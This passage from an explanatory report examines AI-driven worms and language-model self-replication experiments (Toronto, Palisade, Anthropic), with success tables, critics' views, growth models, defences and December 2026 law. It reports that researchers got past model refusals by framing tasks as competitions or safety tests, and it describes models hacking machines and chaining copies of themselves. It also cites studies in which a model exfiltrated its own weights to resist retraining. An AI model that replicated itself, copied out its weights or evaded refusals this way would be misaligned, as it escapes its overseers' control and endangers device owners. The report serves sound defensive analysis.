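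The worm rewrote its own code several times after an attempt failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers had expected it might tamper with anything inside the virtual machines, so they enforced the network's boundaries from outside them. They have withheld the worm's code and many details of its design.

### Palisade's chain of copies

A month earlier, Palisade Research had tested whether a model could break into a server and leave a complete working copy there, including the weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave each model one prompt with the goal and the target's name. The target was a website with a single weakness that was fairly easy to exploit and no additional defences. A run counted as successful if the new copy answered a request.

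Open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models couldn't, because their weights stay on their companies' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The percentages that newspapers quoted leave out runs in which the model refused the task. The table gives the percentages with and without those runs.

| Model | What it installed | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
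|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

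A criminal would care about the first column, because refusals were inconsistent and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as a competition or a safety test. Someone with an open-weight model can also train it not to refuse. The second column is closer to what happened when the researchers simply ran their prompts.

For several models, breaking in was easier than making a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 got full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it cooperated, but only six of those runs ended with a working copy. Opus 4.6, released three months later, broke in almost the same number of times and produced 29 working copies. The improvement was therefore mostly in installing software, a skill that has many legitimate uses and would be hard to leave out when training a good programming assistant.

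The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In the main setup, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. These rates again exclude refusals, and at the third target the model refused 327 of 421 times.

In one run, the researchers used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one prompt and didn't intervene again. The model broke into the second machine, copied itself there and passed on the prompt, and the copy did the same to the third. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, the fourth machine had a working copy, and the researchers stopped the experiment. They had set up each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next target, so the model didn't have to search the internet for one.

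All four machines had data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding such machines that are reachable and poorly protected. They also acknowledge that real websites rarely keep the whole server's login details where their test sites did. None of this work was on home devices.

### Anthropic's Android devices

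Zhou and Freeman studied whether an AI program could spread between cheap devices. They ran a model on TV boxes and tested copying on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. They put a worm on one machine and had the model find the others, send them the files and start a model on each.

GLM-5.2, a large model that also advised ToxNetV2's operator, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, according to 量子位's Chinese-language report *Claude团队又搞事*. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

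量子位 reports that GLM-5.2 was installing a model with eight billion weights, so it wasn't copying itself. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, but the small models already installed could have gone on answering questions.

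So each of the three experiments spread something different:

| | Toronto | Palisade | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model making the decisions | An open-weight model that needs one data-centre processor | Qwen, Claude or GPT | GLM-5.2 |
| Where it ran | A shared pool of processors | Qwen on the attacking machine; Claude and GPT on their companies' servers | A separate server |
| What reached the new machine | The harness; in a separate test, the model too | Qwen with its harness | A model with eight billion weights |
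| How it got in | By exploiting planted weaknesses | By exploiting one planted weakness per target | Through an open port that required no login |

Anthropic also tested the fourth step, starting a model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a good phone, had to get Llama 3.1 8B running on nine types of machine, including a Mac, a gaming PC and a small Nvidia board, and succeeded on eight. This is probably the study's most useful result for judging home devices, because their variety is one of the things that hinders a conventional worm.

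The researchers also let small models leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, although the model's weights didn't change. A worm that passed on such notes could therefore learn from earlier copies' mistakes and get better at handling, say, one brand of TV box without anybody training it.

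### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion weights to match GLM-5.2's performance on their test by the end of 2026, if such models keep improving as fast as they have so far. They call this a rough estimate, and as of December 2026 the forecast is unconfirmed.

In one sense, a small model had already spread end to end before the forecast. Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion weights, completed the full cycle in May, including the break-in. But it ran on a data-centre processor and had one named target at a time, while GLM-5.2 had to deal with a group of Android devices. Whether small models can spread end to end depends a good deal on the test, so I would not treat the end of 2026 as a line between safe and unsafe.

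A model that passed the test would still be too large for the usual cheap TV box, which has 4 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per weight, the model's 30 billion weights take up 15 gigabytes. The worm would have to split the model across a group of boxes, as Anthropic did by hand, and keep the group working while owners switched boxes off. Or it could use the Toronto design, in which a few captured PCs run the model for many weak devices.

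### What the critics say

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, dismissed Anthropic's study. As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no password. In his view, the test was "engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, viewed the study more favorably, as a reminder to watch for when models gain such abilities.

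Zhou and Freeman said much of this themselves. They called their result an upper bound on real-world success because of the missing login, and Saxton quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also described the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. The disagreement is over whether such tests justify a warning that the danger may be months away.

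Kurtzer's point about passwords is correct but weaker than it sounds. Kimwolf spread mostly through an open port of this kind, so the missing login was realistic for many cheap TV boxes. It was unrealistic that all eight devices had such a port and could reach one another, because real boxes mostly sit behind separate home routers. Kimwolf had to use residential proxies to get past those routers, while GLM-5.2 didn't have to find a way past any.

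The objection about the separate server is harder to answer. An AI worm is supposed to be difficult to stop because no single machine controls it, but in this test one did. Anthropic's two results also don't show that a model small enough to run on the devices can spread between them. The TV boxes ran a model with 26 billion weights that didn't spread, and the model that managed the spreading was too large for the devices.

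Palisade's study drew milder criticism. O'Reilly, a security specialist, said in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that malware has copied itself for decades, but that as far as he knew nobody had yet used local language models to do this in the wild. He also noted that the security weaknesses in the study had been placed there deliberately. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the program "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence thought it less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords. He expected criminals to use AI to speed up familiar attacks well before a leading model moved around the internet by itself.

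Watkins and others also told Live Science that copying such large files around a company's network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that companies working on AI move large models all the time, and that their program used several ways of transferring the weights. Both could be right about different networks. In a home, few people would notice a TV box downloading 4 gigabytes, which is about the size of a film.

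### Does anyone have to tell it to spread?

In all three experiments, someone instructed the AI to spread. The Decoder notes that Palisade's study tested whether models can replicate, not whether they are inclined to. That inclination hardly matters if a criminal releases the worm, because the criminal would instruct it to spread. Once released, the worm would act without direction in the sense used earlier.

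There is weaker evidence that a model would start spreading on its own initiative. In one study reviewed by Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when researchers gave them access to a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure. In another, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

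These results suggest that researchers can construct situations in which models try to copy themselves, and that models rarely do so otherwise. Unlike a criminal's worm, a large closed model would also have to get its own weights out of a company's data centre and find computers powerful enough to run them. It could instead install a small open-weight model, as Claude did in Palisade's test, but that would spread the small model rather than the large one.

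AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then as a checkpoint, and dropped it from those thresholds in the 2026 version. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. These rules wouldn't have covered most of the models used in these worms, because those models came from other companies and anyone can download them.

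### How fast could it grow?

Zhou and Freeman think a worm built on small models would be slow, with the number of infected devices doubling over days. Suppose it doubles every three days. Starting from one device, the number N after t days is

N = 2^(t / 3)

If an AI program started on one device and the number of infected devices doubled every three days, about 1.05 million would be infected after 60 days (20 doublings). Hardly anyone would notice during the first month, since only 1,024 devices would be infected on day 30.

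This is an illustration, and it assumes that nothing stops the worm. Now suppose that owners, makers or internet providers clean each device after L days on average. Doubling every three days means that each infected device infects about 0.23 others a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3). Cleaning removes a fraction 1/L of the infected devices a day, so the number grows at the rate

(ln 2) / 3 − 1 / L

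This is zero when L is 3 / ln 2, or about 4.3 days. A device that stays infected for that long infects one other on average, so the number of infected devices stays constant. If devices are cleaned sooner, the worm dies out.

| Average time until cleaning | What happens | Time to reach a million devices |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Doubles every 3 days | 60 days |
| 30 days | Doubles every 3.5 days | 70 days |
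| 10 days | Doubles every 5.3 days | 106 days |
| 5 days | Doubles every 22 days | About 15 months |
| 4.3 days | Stays level | Never |
| 3 days | Halves every 6.8 days | Never |

Cleaning infected devices after a month makes very little difference, while cleaning them after five days instead of ten delays the worm by almost a year. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies just to detect an intrusion. Households are probably much slower. The malware in DoFun's head units may have gone unnoticed for 19 months.

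The threshold also depends on how fast the worm spreads. If the number of infected devices doubled every day, cleaning would have to take less than 1.4 days on average, and if it doubled every week, ten days would be enough.

Running out of targets would slow the worm, but only late in its spread. If two million devices were vulnerable and each infection attempt hit one of them at random, infecting a million would take about 63 days instead of 60, because nearly every device it tried would still be uninfected for most of that time. The supply of devices would limit a model split across 15 boxes much more, since a million copies would need 15 million boxes, more than even Google's estimate for BadBox 2.0.

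An AI worm might not spread exponentially. In the Toronto experiments, the number of infected machines rose in roughly a straight line and then levelled off, even though every new copy could attack others. The network had only 33 machines, enough for about five doublings, so growth may differ on larger networks, but this is the best available measurement of how an AI worm spreads.

A worm's spread also depends on how often its copies succeed. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its attempts against Palisade's first target. At that rate, a copy needs three attempts on average to produce one new copy, and a worm whose copies got only one attempt each would soon disappear.

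Speed also limits the TV boxes. If a worm had to write 100,000 tokens (a guess) to find, enter and set up its next group of devices, a group running at 0.39 tokens a second would need three days for the writing alone, and reading would add more time. The group would have to capture 15 boxes in those three days to double. That could still be possible if the worm used ordinary code for the routine work and the model only when something unexpected happened.

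Palisade's public simulator gives much higher numbers. At the success rate and speed of Claude Opus 4.6, it produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours under ideal conditions, according to Live in the Future, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper bound. The simulated worm never runs short of vulnerable servers with large graphics processors, and in the real test Claude installed Qwen, which had a far lower success rate.

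Conventional malware can already spread faster than most of these estimates. Kimwolf, which didn't use a language model to choose targets, recovered from a takedown within days because so many boxes had the same open port. An AI worm would be most useful to an attacker against devices that differ from one another or no longer have the widely known vulnerability.

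## Which defences work, and who has to apply them?

The most useful defences stop strangers from sending commands to a device and stop attackers from using one hijacked device to reach others. Manufacturers have to provide most of them, because an owner can't close a port they don't know is open. European law will require many of these protections from December 2027, but no current law does much about the vulnerable devices already in people's homes.

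### Chip and device makers

Makers of TV boxes could probably have prevented most Kimwolf infections by switching off Android Debug Bridge before sale. This costs almost nothing and would also stop an AI worm from getting in through the debugging port. It fails if the maker leaves another way in, such as the remote-management backdoor in H96 boxes, or if an owner turns debugging on to install an unofficial app and forgets to turn it off.

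Secure start-up is the chain of signature checks that begins in the BootROM. The device refuses to start an operating system that an attacker has altered, so the attacker can't easily keep control after a restart. The checks don't stop a malicious app from running once the device is on, and a criminal needs only an app to relay traffic. They also fail if the BootROM has a flaw, as in the Qualcomm and Apple chips. And they don't catch malware installed at the factory, as on some BadBox 2.0 devices, because a signature only proves who approved the software.

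Signed updates extend the same check to software that arrives after the sale. They prevent someone who registers a maker's expired web domain from sending the boxes their own code. But Cline's users and the owners of DoFun head units received unwanted software through the genuine update channel. A maker can limit the damage by keeping the signing key away from the servers that distribute updates and sending each update to a few devices first.

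Attestation, in which a device proves which software it is running, can reveal that an attacker has taken over the device, but it doesn't prevent the takeover. A company can require this proof before giving each device access to the company's files, but usually nobody checks a TV box at home. Attestation can also miss malware that enters memory after the device has started.

Limiting the memory that an NPU can reach stops a malicious app from using it to attack the rest of the device. The check that Danduri and Machiry simulated reduced speed by about 15%, and GPUBreach got past a similar barrier on graphics cards.

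Long-term security updates keep unpatched flaws from accumulating. Samsung's patch for its NPU driver reached only phones still eligible for updates. A company that sells a $55 box under a name it may drop next year has little reason to pay for years of patches, so for cheap devices this defence depends heavily on laws that require updates.

### Why patching helps less against a worm that adapts

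In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. It used a flaw its makers had chosen beforehand, and installing a patch that had been available for months was enough to stop it. Guan and colleagues argue that one patch is no longer enough when a worm can look for a different way into each machine.

Suppose a device has three weaknesses, and a worm has a 44% chance of getting in through each, which was the success rate per attempt in the Toronto experiments. If the attempts are independent, the worm gets in 82% of the time. Patching one weakness lowers this to 69%:

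1 − 0.56² ≈ 0.69

Patching a second lowers it to 44%. Against a conventional worm that used only the first weakness, one patch would have been enough.

Isolation reduces the number of machines that a worm can try. A worm keeps growing only if each copy produces more than one new copy on average:

n × s > 1

A worm dies out if n × s stays below 1, where n is the number of uninfected machines each copy can reach and s is the share of them on which it starts a new copy. In the Toronto network, s was about 62%, and the first copy could reach all 33 machines. Defenders relying on patches alone would have to cut s to about 3%. If each copy could reach only one other machine, n × s would be 0.62, and the worm would die out without any patches. This calculation is rough because later copies find many machines already infected and real networks include machines with no usable weakness.

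Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking every request for access, including those from inside the network. Every machine in their own network could reach every other, which they call a worst case. They didn't test a divided network, so their experiments can't show how much dividing it would have slowed the worm.

Removing default access helps against both kinds of worm. The Toronto worm reused passwords from one machine to enter others. These attacks were among its less successful methods, which worked 34% to 49% of the time, and they depended on whether it had already found the right password elsewhere. If every device has its own password, a password stolen from a camera won't work on the video recorder next to it.

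Patching is still worth doing. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of the network, because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. A patch that arrived within a day or two would have protected many machines. Guan and colleagues expect the time available for patching to shrink as models get faster.

### Owners

Owners can install updates to close the flaws that botnets such as Aisuru exploit, unless the maker has stopped producing updates or never produced any. Resetting the device may not remove malware installed at the factory. The only reliable remedy is then to replace the device, but this fails if the household buys another box with the same circuit board under a different name. Buyers of an Android box can at least check that Google has certified it, since the boxes in BadBox 2.0 weren't certified.

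A separate home network limits what a compromised device can reach. Many routers can create a guest network. If a TV box is on the guest network and a laptop is on the main one, malware on the box can't easily attack the laptop. Kimwolf spread from proxy devices to others in the same home, which is good but indirect evidence that separating them helps.

Visitors' phones may need a third network, or a router setting that stops guest devices from contacting each other. Otherwise a visitor's infected phone can still reach the TV box. Some people will also move the box back so they can send films to it from their phones, which usually requires both devices to be on the same network. Even on its own network, a captured box can still relay traffic and click on advertisements, because it needs only an internet connection to do so.

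### Internet providers and police

An internet provider might notice an AI worm when the worm copies its weights, the third of the five steps in spreading. A TV box that uploads 4 gigabytes to another home is more suspicious than one that downloads the same amount, which could be a film. A worm can avoid such uploads by having each new copy download the model from a public site or, as in the Toronto design, by not sending the weights to weak devices.

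False alarms are another problem. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 1,000 of them with an infected device, and a detector that catches 90% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of clean homes. It would flag 900 infected homes and 9,990 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alerts would be correct:

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 0.08

The provider could warn all these customers, but it couldn't reasonably cut them off, because a home's connection may also carry a burglar alarm or a doctor's call.

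Looking for several signs together would reduce the errors. The Toronto worm contacted its other copies through unusual ports, added its own login keys to machines and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues warn that these signs were clear only because they hadn't designed the worm to hide. A criminal could have the model delete logs and imitate normal traffic.

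Proxy companies can also help by blocking requests to home network addresses, as IPIDEA eventually did.

Police takedowns cut the link between operators and captured devices, but they have usually left the devices vulnerable to capture by other criminals. Takedowns work against a botnet with a command server, but are much less useful against a worm whose copies each find their own computing power. Police can also arrest the operators, but a worm without an operator would keep spreading.

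### Model developers

Before releasing an open-weight model, developers can test whether it can break into machines and install copies of itself. Earlier studies underestimated what small models could do, so Guan and colleagues argue that developers should test models together with a harness, because attackers would use them that way.

A bad result would let the developer delay the release or warn device makers which weaknesses the model is good at exploiting. It would do little about models already released, such as the one in the Toronto worm, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Developers also can't rely on refusals, because anyone with the weights can train them away.

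Companies that host models have more control. Both bandcampro and the developer of ToxNetV2 relied on hosted models, so cancelling stolen keys and suspicious accounts would interfere with what criminals do now, but it would not affect a worm that runs its own model.

### The Canadian guidance

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance on edge AI is aimed at organisations, which can employ people to follow it. The guidance has three pillars: defending against attackers who use AI, protecting AI systems, and protecting the people and processes that depend on those systems.

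Under the first, it recommends watching for unusual behaviour rather than relying on signatures of known attacks. Small organisations can start with simple rules, such as automatically isolating a device that makes new outside connections or suddenly uses much more of its processor. Security specialists should also look for sudden changes in how often a device runs its model. This could reveal an attacker using a camera's AI chip at night, but not one running a separate program that the monitoring doesn't count.

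The second pillar treats models as critical software. Organisations should sign each model, check the signature before loading it and, where possible, encrypt each copy so that it works on only one device. The guidance also recommends keeping a list of every model and component, with its origin and version. When a researcher finds a flaw in a model, the organisation can look up which of its devices use that model. Retired devices, such as discarded cameras, may still hold a model and passwords, but destroying the encryption key makes both unreadable.

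The third pillar is a fallback for when the first two fail. Every autonomous system that affects safety should have an off switch or override that works independently of the AI, and machinery should have independent protection, such as a valve that springs back to a safe position. This is the best advice in the guidance for vehicles and robots, because these protections still work when nobody knows how the attacker got in.

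The guidance ends with an exercise in which the organisation asks what a single device decides by itself, which inputs affect those decisions, what happens if an attacker takes the device over, and what fallback exists. A household could do the same with a voice assistant that controls the front door. The assistant decides when to unlock the door, and it responds to sound. An attacker who took it over could let a burglar in, and the fallback might be a manual bolt.

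The guidance offers recommendations, not experimental results, so it is better evidence of what Canadian officials consider good practice than of how many attacks it would prevent. Most of it is also impractical at home, where few people will keep an inventory of the AI models in a device such as a television.

### The law in December 2026

| Law or programme | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover cheap imports? | Does it cover devices already sold? |
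|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply; design duties start on 11 December 2027 | Yes, with duties for importers and retailers | Reporting duties only, unless somebody substantially modifies the product |
| UK product security rules | In force since 29 April 2024 | Yes, with duties for importers and retailers | Not those sold before the rules began |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force for new cars in the EU and several other markets, but not the US | Imported cars, but generally not accessories added later | Not cars sold before it applied |
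| US Covered List | Bars new models of foreign-made routers and some other products | Only in the listed categories | No |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Software restrictions start with model year 2027 | Only products with links to China or Russia | No |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary label | Only if the maker applies | No |

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest, requiring products to be sold without known exploitable flaws, with secure default settings and with protection against unauthorised access. A TV box that accepts commands from anyone would plainly fail. Makers must also supply free security updates, separate from new features where possible, so an owner could refuse a new AI model and still get the patches. According to the copy of the Act on Springlex (2024), makers must support a product for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter.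 Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Most of these requirements are still a year away, according to the timeline on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, but makers must already report flaws that attackers are exploiting. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of finding out, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

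Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that this duty extends to older products, even those the maker no longer supports. But makers don't have to search their old products for problems, so a company that never examines them may have nothing to report. Reporting a flaw in an unsupported product also doesn't oblige the company to fix it.

If somebody substantially modifies an older product after December 2027, the full rules apply to it. A major new AI feature might count as a substantial modification, which could give makers a reason to stop adding features to old devices.

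The United Kingdom's rules are narrower but already in force. *The UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Product Security) regime* sets out three requirements. Each product's password must be unique or chosen by the user, and makers must explain how to report security problems and publish the date until which they will provide updates. The rules set no minimum support period, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one. The password rule would stop a botnet like Mirai from using factory passwords, but it is less clear whether it covers ports that require no password, which Kimwolf usually used to get in.

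Importers and retailers can't lawfully supply a product in the UK without a statement that it complies. The penalties include recalls and fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, according to *New product security regime for smart devices*. The rules will be harder to enforce against an obscure brand that ships directly to customers from abroad, and the EU will have the same problem. The UK government's *Regulations* also exclude most laptops and desktop computers, the home machines best able to run an attacker's model.

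Cars have separate rules. Hannes Snellman's *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* lists them among the products the EU Act excludes, and the UK exempted them in February 2025 because other legislation covers them. The main international rule is UN Regulation 155. Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car in countries that apply it, an authority must approve the manufacturer's system for managing cyber risks during design, production and use. The system must cover risks from suppliers, which is relevant because researchers in Kaspersky's audit reached a whole fleet through a contractor.

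The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. The Nissan Leaf in the steering demonstration dates from 2020, so that attack doesn't show how well the regulation works. The approval covers the car as it leaves the factory, so it doesn't include a head unit that the owner buys later, like those with DoFun software. The UK's exemption includes components intended for vehicles, so some head units might be covered by neither set of rules.

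The United States has mostly restricted products by origin. In March 2026, the FCC, the communications regulator, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made home routers unless the defence or homeland security department approves them. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes a shift from restricting particular suppliers to restricting whole categories of technology. The new categories also include drones, power inverters and advanced robots (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026), but not TV boxes.

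Router models that the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to revoke some older authorisations.

The ban nearly made existing routers less safe, because the FCC's rules prohibit many changes to listed equipment and would have blocked security updates. The agency had to waive the prohibition, and its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) now allows such updates until at least January 2029, when many of these routers will probably still be in use. Country of origin is also a poor measure of security, since routers made in America can have weak passwords too.

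The Cyber Trust Mark would give American buyers more information about a device's security. But Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that the programme's first administrator withdrew after the FCC's chairman investigated its links to China. The FCC (2026) chose a replacement in April, but the programme is not yet fully in place. The label is also voluntary, so the makers of the worst boxes are unlikely to apply for it.

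The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts connected vehicles and their software if they have links to China or Russia. Restrictions on communications hardware follow in model year 2030, or in January 2029 for parts without a model year. Importers and manufacturers must declare to BIS each year that they comply. BIS has since issued three general exemptions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban on Connected Vehicles Narrowed with General Authorizations*. The rule addresses the risk of a foreign government ordering a supplier to misuse its access. It would not have prevented the attack on the Leaf, which exploited ordinary programming mistakes.

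### Should owners be able to unlock their devices?

A locked device runs only the system software that its maker has signed. The case for locking is that a device that lets its owner replace this software may also let a thief, a dishonest repairer or malware replace it. Owners also make mistakes, and some installed BadBox 2.0 themselves, in doctored apps from unofficial stores. The victims are often other people, such as the owners of a website that an infected device helps to knock offline. In a car, a badly modified brake controller could kill someone in another vehicle.

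The case against locking devices is that owners have paid for them and may have good reasons to change them. When a maker stops providing updates, an owner who can install other software may be able to keep a working device secure, but the owner of a locked one has to throw it away or accept the risk. Locking can also make independent repairs difficult, and it may leave owners with no way to remove an AI model they don't want reading their screen.

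Locking devices can also hide wrongdoing. Brundage found Kimwolf's open ports by buying TV boxes and examining them, and the SafetyCore researchers could test Google's filter because they could copy the model from a phone. If a factory installs a backdoor and then locks the device, secure start-up would protect the backdoor by blocking any clean software the owner tried to install and starting the maker's infected version.

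Much of the dispute is about who decides which software is acceptable. The Canadian guidance tells organisations to allow only approved and signed models on their devices. The organisation that owns the device approves the models in that case, whereas the maker of a locked phone decides what software it can run. The EU Act requires protection against changes "not authorised by the user", which suggests that lawmakers saw the owner's changes differently from an attacker's, but the wording doesn't clearly oblige makers to offer a way to unlock the device.

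Some phones, including many of Google's Pixels, already have a compromise. The owner can unlock the start-up process, but has to confirm this on the phone itself, which then erases its data and shows a warning whenever it starts. Someone attacking over the internet can't easily do this unnoticed, and a thief who does it doesn't get the owner's photographs. However, some banking apps don't run on unlocked phones, and a fraudster could still talk an owner through the steps. A buyer who doesn't understand the warning also isn't protected from a dishonest shop that alters the phone before selling it.

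Different parts of a device can have different rules. A carmaker could let owners replace the software that runs the screen while keeping the brake and steering software locked, as long as the gateway between the two works.
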